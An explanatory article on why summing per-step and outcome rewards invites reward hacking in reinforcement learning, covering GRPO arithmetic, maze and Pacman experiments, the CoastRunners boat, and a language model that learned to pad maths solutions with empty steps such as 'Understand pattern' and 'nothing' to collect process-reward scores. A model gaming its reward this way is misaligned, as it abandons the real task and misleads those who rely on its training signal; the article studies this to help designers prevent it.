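# Why adding per-step rewards to outcome rewards can cause reward hacking in reinforcement learning, and how to avoid it

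## What are outcome rewards and per-step rewards, and why combine them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward is a number, and the designer of the task decides when the agent receives one. An outcome reward comes once, at the end of an attempt, and depends on whether the agent solved the task. A per-step reward comes during the attempt, for an individual step. Outcome rewards are close to what the designer wants but hard to learn from. Many training set-ups therefore add per-step rewards, which are easier to learn from but further from the goal. An agent trained on the sum can learn behavior its designer never intended.

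### How an agent learns from reward

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introduction to the field, sets out the standard vocabulary. A state is a complete description of the agent's world at one moment, such as the position of every piece on a board. An action is what the agent does in that state. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action. In modern systems the policy is a neural network that takes in the state and puts out a probability for each possible action, and training adjusts the network's parameters. A trajectory is one complete attempt at a task, from the first step to the last, and the return is the sum of all rewards in it, with later ones possibly discounted:

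R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here τ is the trajectory, rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. When γ is below 1, a reward counts for less the later it arrives. For example, a reward of 10 that arrives after 20 steps adds the full 10 to the return with γ = 1, 8.2 with γ = 0.99, and only 1.2 with γ = 0.9. Training for language models often uses no discounting, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives γ = 1.0 as a common setting.

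The aim of training is a policy with the highest possible expected return. Policy-gradient methods, the family most used for language models, work towards it by sampling. The agent runs its current policy, and the training algorithm then shifts the parameters so that actions with good results become more probable. One formula covers the idea:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

J(θ) is the expected return of a policy π with parameters θ, ∇ gives the direction of steepest increase, and E is an average over trajectories. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make action aₜ more probable in state sₜ. The advantage, A, multiplies this term and sets how far to move the parameters and whether to move them in that direction or the opposite one.

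The advantage is the reward obtained minus a baseline, which is the reward expected in that situation. If the policy collects 5 on average from some state, an action that led to 7 has an advantage of +2 and an action that led to 4 has an advantage of −1. Training makes the first action more likely and the second less likely. Without a baseline, training would reinforce both actions, since 7 and 4 are both positive, and the policy would come to favor the better one only over many samples. A baseline that does not depend on the chosen action leaves the average direction of learning unchanged and can remove much of the noise.

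Methods differ in where the baseline comes from. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a long-established method, trains a second copy of the network to predict the return from each point in a trajectory. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, saves the cost of that copy through group normalisation. The policy makes several attempts at the same problem, and the advantage of attempt i is its distance from the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

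Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation)

Each attempt at a problem earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. If one of four attempts succeeds, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the successful attempt gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73.

| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
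| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

A rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one, and the policy learns nothing from a group in which all attempts have the same outcome. The size of the reward for a solution doesn't affect the advantages, because raising it from 1 to 10 multiplies both the standard deviation and the distance from the mean by the same factor.

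### Why an outcome reward alone is hard to learn from

The last row of the table is the usual case on a hard problem. If a policy solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of four contains at least one success only about 4% of the time (1 − 0.99⁴). The other 96% of groups use as much computing but don't change the policy.

Even when an attempt succeeds, the outcome reward does not show which steps led to the success, a difficulty known as the credit-assignment problem. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that with outcome rewards only, GRPO gives every step in a trajectory the same advantage. If a proof fails with eleven sound lines and one mistake, training makes all twelve lines less probable. Training also makes mistakes more probable when they appear in a proof that succeeds by luck. These errors average out over enough attempts, because sound lines appear in successes more often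 than unsound ones, but long trajectories can require a very large number of attempts.

The same difficulty affects models that learn to grade solutions. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) observe in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI study, that most model-written solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere. Labeling another one "wrong" therefore adds little information, while labeling each step shows where the error is.

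### What counts as a step, and who grades it

In a grid world, a small test environment where the agent moves between squares on a board, a step is one move, and the environment fixes its size. In a written solution, a step is usually a line of text. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, a 2022 DeepMind study by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, treated each line as one action. The policy receives the problem and the lines so far, then produces the next line. The model decides where each line ends, so it partly controls the number of steps. For an agent that uses tools, a step is typically one call, such as a web search, a command or a file edit, together with its result.

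Tool calls are harder to grade than lines of mathematics. A grader can check a line of algebra on its own, but it may not be clear until the end whether opening a certain file was a good idea. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that graders in such settings have to estimate an action's value from eventual outcomes.

The most direct way to grade steps is to have people do it. Uesato's annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that contained false information or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. They produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions and published them as PRM800K. Their labellers could call a step positive, negative or neutral, where "neutral" covered steps that were correct and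 reasonable but brought the solution no closer. In the first phase, the labellers graded several alternatives for each next step, and the solution then continued from a random positive one, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Solutions built this way often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps and made little progress. A grader that checks only whether a step is correct will give full marks to steps like these.

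A policy may write millions of solutions during training, too many for people to score, so a trained model called a process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution instead. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines a PRM as a model that takes the problem, the earlier steps and the current step, and outputs the probability that the current step is correct. An outcome reward model (ORM) takes the problem and a complete solution, and predicts whether the final answer is correct.

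The labels that train a PRM don't have to come from people. *LeanPRM* (2026) lists several other sources, the best known of which is sampled continuations. A model is given a solution up to a certain step and finishes it several times, and the step's score is the fraction of attempts that reach the right answer. If six of eight do, the step scores 0.75. Math-Shepherd (2023) grades steps this way, and its successor OmegaPRM scales the procedure up with tree search. *LeanPRM* gets its labels from Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

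Another option is to have a strong language model judge the steps. For a benchmark of mathematical reasoning, *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) showed Google's Gemini 3 Pro the correct final answer and had it mark each step valid or invalid, then trained a smaller model to reproduce the marks. In a second part of the benchmark, a judge checks the steps against a short list of assertions the solution needs to establish.

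Different kinds of graders produce scores that mean different things. A human label is a judgment of the step itself, while a continuation score is an estimate of how likely one particular model is to succeed from that point on. A mistake from which the model usually recovers therefore gets a low score from a person but a high one from sampling. Every learned grader also makes mistakes that a policy can exploit. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* criticizes PRMs mainly for this reason, arguing that they bring back, at every step, the kind of gameable learned judge that checkable outcome rewards had removed.

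### What the first comparisons found

Uesato and colleagues ran the first broad comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They trained one version of a 70-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on final answers alone, and another to imitate human-written solutions line by line. When each version sampled 96 solutions per problem and took a majority vote, the two had similar final-answer error rates, 23.5% and 22.3% respectively.

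Their reasoning differed more. Among solutions with the right final answer, raters found at least one bad step in 19.8% of those from the outcome-trained version and 11.4% of those from the imitator. One solution used the claim that "there are 2 days in a day" to reach the correct number of face masks. When a reward model picked the best of the samples, the figures fell to 12.4% for the outcome-trained version and between 3.5% and 4.4% for the imitator. These numbers are noisy, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. They are based on 200 solutions per version, and the 12.4% is an average that becomes 2.1% if both raters must object to a solution and 22.8% if one objection is enough.

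The DeepMind team also trained a policy with step grades, but did not add them up as rewards. At each step the policy proposed 96 candidate next lines and the PRM picked the best one. The policy later learned to imitate the finished solutions. The result was 12.9% wrong answers and 3.8% flawed reasoning, compared with 12.7% and 3.4% when an ORM picked among whole solutions, so step grades brought no visible gain over an outcome-trained grader. The PRM compared each line only with alternatives for the same position, and writing more lines did not raise any score.

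Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, from the MATH dataset of competition mathematics, and models built on GPT-4. A fixed model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and a grader chose one solution per problem. They report that the PRM's choice was right on 78.2% of problems, the ORM's on 72.4% and a majority vote on 69.6%. The comparison was uneven because the two graders were trained on different data. In a smaller experiment, the team trained both kinds of grader on the same solutions, with the large PRM replacing the human labellers, and step grading still did clearly better.

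To get one score per solution, the team in this study multiplied the PRM's probabilities for all steps. With a probability of 0.98 per step, a ten-step solution scores 0.82 and a twenty-step solution 0.67, so extra steps lower the score, whereas they would raise a sum of positive grades. The study also did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions. OpenAI's summary, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), describes a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning", but the experiments used the grades only to select among finished answers. Those answers came from a policy that had never adapted to the grader, whereas reinforcement learning moves the policy towards whatever the grader scores highly, including steps it scores highly by mistake. The success of step grades in selecting answers is therefore weak evidence about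 what happens when they are used as a reward.

### The combined objective and reward hacking

The simplest way to train on both signals is to add them:

R(τ) = R_outcome(τ) + w · (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

T is the number of steps in the trajectory, rₜ is now the per-step reward for step t, and w is a weight that the designer chooses. The discount factor is 1 here.

Adding per-step rewards provides a learning signal even when every attempt in a group fails. For example, if four failed attempts contain 5, 3, 2 and 2 correct steps, and each correct step earns a reward of 1 with weight w = 0.1, their returns are 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. Group normalisation turns these into advantages of +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82, whereas the outcome reward alone would give four zeros. However, a small w does not guarantee that the per-step rewards have a small influence. When all outcomes are equal, dividing by the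 standard deviation cancels w, so w = 0.001 would give exactly the same advantages.

This calculation still gives all steps of one attempt the same advantage. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) also describes a version of GRPO that uses step rewards. This version normalises the step rewards, then gives each token (a word fragment, the unit in which a language model produces text) the sum of the normalised rewards from the steps that follow. Early and late lines of the same solution can then receive different credit.

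The risk is reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way that does not serve the reward's intended purpose. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It uses a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, and a proxy reward, which the agent receives. The pair is hackable if one policy can score higher than another under the proxy but lower under the true reward.

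Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic. The robot therefore gets a reward of 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner values the second result twice as much. Skalse and colleagues also proved that hackability is very hard to rule out. Across all policies, including those that choose actions at random with any probabilities, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one reward is constant or both rank every policy identically.

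Almost any proxy is hackable by that standard, and the definition does not show whether training will lead to a bad policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a narrower definition. It starts with a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy obtained.

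In the combined objective, the outcome reward is closer to what the designer wants, though the face-mask solution shows that it is also a proxy. The sum of per-step rewards is more vulnerable to reward hacking, because a policy can raise it by taking better steps or just by taking more steps.

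## How can payment for steps make an agent slower?

An agent in a small maze can reach the exit by two routes, and both earn an outcome reward of 10. The short route takes 12 steps and earns two per-step rewards of 2, one for picking up a key and one for opening its door. The long route takes 24 steps and passes through three locked doors, so the agent earns six of these per-step rewards. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with these rewards in which the agent learned to take the long route.

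### The arithmetic of a detour

Without discounting, the returns are:

- short route: 10 + 2 × 2 = 14
- long route: 10 + 6 × 2 = 22

The agent earns 8 more reward by taking twice as long. Training moves the policy towards the higher return, which includes no penalty for the twelve extra steps.

To see when this happens in general, write B for the outcome reward, b for the reward per paid step, and n for the number of paid steps on a route. The long route beats the short one when

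B + n_long · b > B + n_short · b

The outcome reward B cancels, and so does the per-step reward b as long as it is positive, leaving n_long > n_short. A detour therefore earns more total reward if it contains even one more rewarded step than the direct route, however many unrewarded steps come with it. Shrinking the per-step reward doesn't help. At 0.01 per rewarded step, the long route still earns more, 10.06 to 10.02.

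For the short route to win, delay has to cost something. If every step costs c, and T is the number of steps on a route, the detour pays when

(n_long − n_short) · b > c · (T_long − T_short)

In the example, the long route scores higher when 8 > 12c, so any penalty above two thirds of a point per step makes the short route better. The other common way to penalize delay is to use a discount factor below 1.

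Group normalisation can turn a small difference in return into a strong training signal. Suppose four attempts all reach the exit, two by the short route and two by the long one. Their returns are 14, 14, 22 and 22, with a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of 4. The short attempts get an advantage of −1 and the long ones +1. Training then makes the short route less likely, although it solves the task in half the time. With the outcome reward alone, all four advantages would be 0.

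### Correct grades do not remove the incentive

The agent in the maze earns its step rewards without exploiting any mistake. Each key fits a door, each door is on a way to the exit, and each rewarded step brings the agent closer to the exit along the route it has taken. Even a perfect grader would reward all six steps, because it judges only whether each step is sound. To judge whether a step was necessary, it would have to compare the agent's route with one the agent did not take.

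Per-step rewards can also favor longer written solutions. A 12-line proof and a 24-line proof of the same theorem can both be correct. The longer one may check each intermediate result by a second method or prove an unnecessary lemma. If every correct line earns a reward of 1, the longer proof earns 12 more. A model can also split one line of algebra into two correct lines, which is the simplest form of step inflation. When all T lines of a solution are correct and each earns b, the return is B + bT, so a more accurate grader doesn't remove the incentive to add correct lines.

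A finer grading scale would prevent some of this slowdown, because a designer could give no reward for the idle steps that OpenAI's labellers called "neutral". It would not change the result in the maze, where every key and door on the long route is real progress.

### What a larger outcome reward changes

Making the outcome reward much larger than the per-step rewards doesn't change which route returns more if there is no discounting, because the agent collects the same outcome reward either way. With an outcome reward of 1,000, the short route returns 1,004 and the long one 1,012, so the long route still returns 8 more.

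An attempt that never reaches the exit can still score higher than the short route if it collects enough per-step rewards, but a larger outcome reward raises the number of steps this takes. When the outcome reward is 10, eight rewarded steps are enough, for a total of 16 against the short route's 14. When the outcome reward is 1,000, it takes 503 rewarded steps.

Discounting also changes which route the agent chooses. With γ = 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its remaining value for each step of delay. The exit comes on the 12th step of the short route, after 11 steps of delay, so an outcome reward of 1,000 is worth 1,000 × 0.9¹¹ ≈ 314 at the start. On the long route it is worth 1,000 × 0.9²³ ≈ 89. The difference of 225 is far more than the 12 points from all six per-step rewards combined.

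The full returns depend on when the per-step rewards arrive. The table is based on rewards arriving on steps 3 and 6 of both routes, and also on steps 9, 12, 15 and 18 of the long one.

| Outcome reward | Discount factor | Return of short route | Return of long route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 14 | 22 | long |
| 10 | 0.9 | 5.94 | 5.97 | long |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,004 | 1,012 | long |
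| 1,000 | 0.9 | 316.6 | 93.7 | short |

The two routes in the second row have nearly equal returns. If the last four payments on the long route came three steps later, its return would fall to 5.35, below that of the short route. Discounting alone therefore does not reliably keep an agent from preferring the long route when the outcome reward is small.

If the outcome reward is large, however, even a slight discount is enough to deter slowness. At γ = 0.999, an outcome reward of 1,000 loses about 12 points over the twelve extra steps, more than the 8 that the agent gains from the extra doors. An outcome reward of 10 loses only 0.12. Raising the outcome reward therefore deters slowness only if delay reduces the agent's return, though it deters failure either way. With γ = 1, a common setting for language models, delay doesn't reduce the return unless the designer adds a separate penalty.

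Some recent systems do use a discount. *IterResearch* (2025), which trains agents to do research over many rounds, sets the discount factor γ to 0.995 and compares a success in 5 steps with a success in 20. The third step of the shorter attempt earns 7.8% more than the third step of the longer one, which favors short attempts when nothing else distinguishes them. In the maze, the long route gains about 7.5 points from the extra doors. With an outcome reward of 10, the same discount would take only 0.55 points off that route, so the agent would still choose it. With an outcome reward of 1,000, the discount would take off 55 points, and the agent would choose the short route.

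A large outcome reward can also hide the problem for a while. Suppose a group contains two short successes, one long success and one failure that collected two per-step rewards, with no discounting. At an outcome reward of 10, group normalisation gives each short success an advantage of 0.08 and the long one 1.33. At 1,000 the figures are 0.57 and 0.59, so training mostly pushes the policy away from failure and barely distinguishes between the routes. But once the policy solves the maze every time, the rewards in a group differ only by the 8 points that separate the long route from the short one. In an evenly split group, the advantages then return to −1 for the short route and +1 for the long one, and training pushes at full strength towards the slow route.

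### Detours, loops and attempts that never end

The maze is an example of a detour through one-time rewards. A door stays open once the agent has opened it, so the agent can earn each reward only once per attempt. This limits the damage, because after the agent has collected every reward, it can gain more only by finishing.

Repeatable rewards have no such limit. If the agent could lock and reopen a door for a reward of 2 each time, every repetition would add 2 to its undiscounted return.

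Whether a loop also stops the agent from finishing depends on the discount. Suppose the agent stands one step from the exit. It can finish now and earn B. Or it can first go round a loop of L steps, earn b on the first of them, and then finish, which is worth b + γ^L · B. The loop is better if

b > (1 − γ^L) · B

The right-hand side is the discounted reward the agent loses by delaying the outcome by one lap. If the reward from a lap exceeds this loss once, it does so every time the agent returns to the start of the loop, so the best policy never finishes. With γ = 0.9 and an outcome reward of 10, the loss is 1 for a one-step loop, 1.9 for a two-step loop and 2.71 for a three-step loop. A per-step reward of 2, earned once per lap, would therefore trap the agent in the two-step loop but not the three-step loop. Raising the outcome reward to 1,000 increases the loss for a two-step loop to 190.

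With γ = 1, delaying the outcome reward doesn't reduce its value, so any repeatable reward makes another lap worthwhile. If attempts have a fixed time limit, the best undiscounted policy is to loop until just enough steps remain to reach the exit. Increasing the outcome reward doesn't shorten the looping, because the agent still collects the full reward at the end. An agent that overestimates the time left will fail the task.

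An agent that earns reward for remaining in a certain state, or simply for staying alive, may also stay where it is and never finish. In the formula, this is a loop of one step.

### What subgoal rewards do to learning speed and route length

Zhai and colleagues set out to explain why rewarding subgoals makes learning faster. They mainly distinguish one-way subgoals, which an agent can visit at most once per attempt, from subgoals it can revisit. A food pellet in Pacman is one-way because it disappears when the player eats it, whereas an agent can return to a square in an open maze.

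Their theory covers worlds in which each action has one definite result, and it measures learning by value iteration. This procedure estimates a value for each state, which is the maximum discounted reward the agent can collect from there. All values start at zero. Each sweep recalculates every value from those of the neighboring states, so information about a reward travels back one step per sweep. A greedy policy picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and the discounted value of the state it leads to.

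With an outcome reward alone, a state d steps from the goal ends up with the value γ^(d−1) · B. This value rises with every step towards the goal, so the greedy policy follows the shortest path. But the reward doesn't affect the starting state's value until the number of sweeps equals that state's distance from the goal. In a four-by-four maze with the goal eight steps away, this takes eight sweeps. Zhai and colleagues show that two subgoals along the way cut the number to three, the longest distance between one reward and the next.

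In that maze, every route to the goal passes the same subgoals in the same order, so routes differ only in how long the rewards take to arrive, and the greedy policy still takes the shortest. But when different routes pass different subgoals and the outcome reward is not much larger than a subgoal reward, the greedy policy heads for the nearest subgoal, then for the nearest one after that. It eventually reaches the goal because one-way subgoals run out, but it may take a much longer route than necessary.

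The paper also gives a condition under which the agent ignores a subgoal and goes straight to the goal. Let the goal be d steps away and the nearest subgoal d_I steps away, with at least h steps between any two subgoals and between any subgoal and the goal. Going straight to the goal is worth γ^(d−1) · B. Going to the subgoal first earns b after d_I steps and the outcome reward at least h steps later, which is worth at most γ^(d_I−1) · (b + γ^h · B). The direct way is better when

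d < d_I + log_{1/γ} [ B / (b + γ^h · B) ]

This form holds when B is at least b / (1 − γ^h), the value of an endless sequence of subgoals spaced h steps apart. For a smaller B, the alternative to the goal is that endless sequence, and the expression in square brackets becomes (1 − γ^h) · B / b. The theorem also requires d to be less than d_I + h − 1.

With γ = 0.9, b = 2, h = 3 and an outcome reward of 10, the logarithm is 0.7, so the agent is guaranteed to go straight to the goal only if the goal is no farther away than the nearest subgoal. Raising the outcome reward to 1,000 raises the logarithm to 2.97, but the additional requirement limits the margin to less than 2, so the hundredfold increase extends the guarantee by only one step. Zhai and colleagues stress that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and agents in their experiments found shortest paths well outside them.

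Their theory doesn't cover subgoals that an agent can revisit, but they give an example of what can go wrong with them. In a world of a few squares, entering a certain square earns 100, reaching the goal earns 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the agent walks into the wall from the rewarded square, it stays there, and this counts as entering the square again. Staying forever is worth 100 + 90 + 81 + … = 1,000, so the greedy policy never leaves the square.

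Less extreme numbers would also keep the agent from finishing. By the formula for a one-step loop, any reward above 1, a tenth of the outcome reward, is enough. With γ = 0.99, the threshold falls to 0.1.

Zhai and colleagues recommend keeping rewards for states the agent can revisit small relative to the outcome reward. They cite the rewards researchers used to train an agent for the video game Dota 2. Winning earned 5, and one-time achievements earned similar amounts, such as 2.25 to 4.5 for destroying a tower and 6 for destroying a barracks. Repeatable actions earned only 0.002 for gaining experience and 0.006 for gaining gold. How small these rewards must be depends on how often the agent can collect them and how much it loses by delaying.

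### Pacman and the locked doors

In a small game of Pacman, the player wins by eating every pellet before a ghost catches it. The reward was 10 for winning and -10 for losing. The experiment compared how often the greedy policy won under four combinations of per-step rewards.

| Reward per pellet | Reward per move survived | Wins after 500 training games | After 1,000 | After 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
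| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 33.0% | 78.0% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 12.9% |

Rewarding the agent for pellets made learning much faster. After 1,000 games, an agent that got 10 points per pellet won 93.6% of the time, while an agent with only the outcome reward had hardly begun to win. By 2,500 games, the outcome-only agent had nearly caught up.

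Adding a reward for survival undid the gain. The cleanest comparison is between the two rows with 1 point per pellet, where the win rate drops from 98.4% to 12.9%. The agent earned as much by surviving ten moves as by winning, and it could collect the survival reward on every move while it avoided the ghost. It concentrated on dodging, left pellets uneaten, and eventually got caught. The agent lost most of its games even though the reward was accurate in the sense that surviving is necessary for winning.

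The team also measured learning speed in grid worlds. In a maze with a single path, agents earned 10 at the exit and, in one version, 1 at each of several marked squares. After 36 training episodes, all 100 agents with the marked squares solved the maze, compared with 10 of 100 without them. A larger grid had three routes to the exit, each behind locked doors. There, all 100 agents that also earned rewards for keys and doors reached the exit after 80 episodes. With the outcome reward alone, 10 of 100 reached it after 80 episodes and 74 of 100 after 160.

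The numbers in the two-route example come from the 4-Door grid, which also has three routes. Zhai and colleagues trained 100 agents with an outcome reward of 10 and another 100 with an outcome reward of 1,000. In both settings, the discount factor was 0.9 and each key or door gave a reward of 2.

| Training episodes | Solved, outcome reward 10 | Average steps | Solved, outcome reward 1,000 | Average steps |
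|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64 of 100 | 95.5 | 71 of 100 | 84.4 |
| 150 | 99 of 100 | 24.7 | 100 of 100 | 22.5 |
| 350 | 100 of 100 | 22.7 | 100 of 100 | 20.9 |
| 1,550 | 100 of 100 | 23.4 | 100 of 100 | 13.0 |
| 3,150 | 100 of 100 | 24.0 | 100 of 100 | 12.2 |

With an outcome reward of 10, further training made the agents slower. They averaged 22.7 steps after 350 episodes, when some still took shorter routes. By 3,150 episodes, every agent took 24 steps and collected all 12 points in per-step rewards. Their success rate stayed at 100% throughout, so a designer who tracked only success rate would have missed the change.

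With an outcome reward of 1,000, the agents also took longer routes at first. They reached the exit reliably from episode 150, but most needed more than a thousand episodes to find the short route. The per-step rewards trained them early on to reach the exit, and the discounted outcome reward later trained them to reach it quickly.

Three methods that use neural networks, including PPO, showed the same pattern. The test worlds are small and have no randomness, and the agent sees the whole grid, so the step counts are weak evidence about other tasks. The results do confirm that ordinary learning algorithms find the slow route when it earns more reward.

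### The bicycle, the soccer robot and the boat

Researchers knew about repeatable rewards long before Zhai's experiments. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first attempts, the agent earned reward for moving closer to the goal and lost nothing for moving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point. About half of each circle led towards the goal, so every lap earned a net reward. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes the original paper: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

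Klassen's lecture illustrates the problem with a few states in a row. Each ordinary move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move toward the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so each pair earns 1 and leaves the agent where it was. Without discounting or a time limit, going back and forth eventually earns more than the 100 at the goal. The penalty on every move doesn't prevent this, because two moves lose only 2 points and the bonus for the forward step is 3.

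Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes the bicycle agent as being rewarded for balancing instead of for driving towards the goal. The balancing rewards add up until they outweigh the reward for arriving, and the agent circles if turning towards the goal risks a fall. The passage Klassen quotes supports the other version, with the one-sided reward for driving towards the goal. The agent circles in both versions, but in Parr's it earns reward for staying upright, much like the survival reward in Pacman.

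In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues recreated the bicycle problem on a 20-by-20 grid. The agent started in the top left corner, the goal was in the bottom right, and every move right or down earned a reward of 1. Over 100 episodes the agent got worse at reaching the goal, because it found a cycle of moves that kept earning reward despite a discount factor of 0.99. At that discount, alternating between right and left forever is worth about 50. The direct route is worth about 33 for its roughly 40 rewarded moves, plus the discounted reward for arriving. The direct route is therefore worth more only if the reward at the goal is at least roughly 25 times the reward for a single move.

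The soccer robot comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. As *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) retells it, the designers rewarded the robot for touching the ball, and it learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the general pattern as switching between a state in which the agent touches the ball and one in which it does not. Each lap of this loop takes two steps, so if γ is 0.99, the formula implies that a lap loses the robot 2% of the reward for scoring, even if it could score at once. Ng and colleagues traced such failures to per-step rewards that are not potential-based, which means they do not equal the discounted score of the new state minus the score of the old one.

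The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players are supposed to finish the course quickly and ahead of the others, but earn points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned from the game's score. It found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing its movements to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% higher than human players.

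Google DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that made going in circles the best policy. Unlike the maze, the boat race had a score that, by OpenAI's account, did not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that a high score would reflect finishing the race, so the agent received per-step rewards, with little or no reward at the end to offset them.

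Discussing the same case in *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) note that rewarding a player for items along a path is a reasonable way to keep it on the path, unless the items reappear. The same reward function can therefore be harmless on one track and exploitable on another, so a designer has to examine the reward function and the track together.

Another example in their collection comes from StarCraft II, where the designers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units. Some units in the game regenerate their shields, and the agents learned to leave these units alive, wait for the shields to recover, and damage them again. Damage normally brings a unit closer to destruction, so the designers had in effect treated it as a one-time reward, but regeneration let the agents collect it repeatedly.

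Dharna and colleagues also describe a competition in NetHack, a dungeon game so difficult that agents almost never finish it. Agents rewarded only for finishing have nothing to learn from, so designers commonly reward the game's score, which counts kills, gold and descents to deeper levels. Many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters. A larger reward for finishing the game would have made little difference to agents that had never finished it.

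*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns that a web agent rewarded separately for each form field it fills in will fill in fields repeatedly and never submit the form.

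## What happened when step rewards were used to train language models?

A language model decides where each of its steps ends, so unlike an agent in a maze, it can add rewarded steps without getting any closer to an answer. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu et al., 2024) gave the first detailed report of a model learning to do this. The paper tested whether learned graders, which are good at picking out correct solutions, would also help during training. Adding scores from a process reward model (PRM) to the outcome reward made the language model worse than it was before training.

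### A model that learned to write empty steps

The team used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems. A correct final answer earned 5 points, and a PRM added a score between 0 and 1 for each step. A further term penalized the model for drifting too far from its original behavior. In the PRM's training data, a step counted as correct if at least one of eight continuations sampled from a larger model reached the right answer.

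The table shows accuracy on the MATH test problems. In the "greedy" column the model always writes its most probable next token, and in the "sampled" column it draws each token at random according to its probability. An epoch is one pass through the training problems.

| Reward during training | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Outcome reward | 30.58% | 27.05% |
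| Outcome reward + ORM score | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Outcome reward + PRM scores, epoch 1 | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Outcome reward + normalised PRM scores, epoch 2 | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| Outcome reward + normalised PRM scores, epoch 5 | 12.36% | 12.84% |

The 11.16% figure overstates the PRM's performance, because the team reported the result from an early epoch and accuracy fell later. The ORM's score made no difference, probably because the training program could already check the final answer.

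Solutions grew much longer during the PRM run and contained more steps. In one example, the model had to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. Its first steps were short instructions that contained no mathematics, such as "Understand pattern" (which scored 0.98), "Find known numbers" (0.97) and "Solve" (0.93). Later steps shrank to an emoji (0.20) and the words "ready" (0.12) and "nothing" (0.13). The whole solution had a return of 146.42. Each step can earn at most 1 and a correct answer earns 5, so the model must have written more than 140 steps.

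Six empty instructions, scored at about 0.95 each, earn more than a correct answer. Nonsense steps also add to the return, because a PRM's score is a probability and can't fall below zero. Even a step that the PRM rates as almost certainly bad adds a little. At an average score of 0.15, it takes 34 nonsense steps to earn more than a correct answer.

The maze agents that took the long route were also rewarded for extra steps, but they still reached the exit. In this run, the answers probably became wrong because doing real work risked lowering the reward. A mistake in a calculation should lower the PRM's scores for all the steps after it, whereas "Find known numbers" can't be wrong. Short steps also leave room for more rewards if solutions have a maximum length. In both collapsed runs, greedy accuracy fell below sampled accuracy, the reverse of the usual order, which suggests that padding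 had become the model's most probable behavior.

Gao and colleagues also tested the reward without training a model. They took a correct solution to one word problem and padded it by hand in two ways. One version ended in nonsense steps such as "Step done" and "Step end", and the other repeated a step from the middle. Both earned far higher returns than the original, so a policy that maximizes this reward should produce padded solutions.

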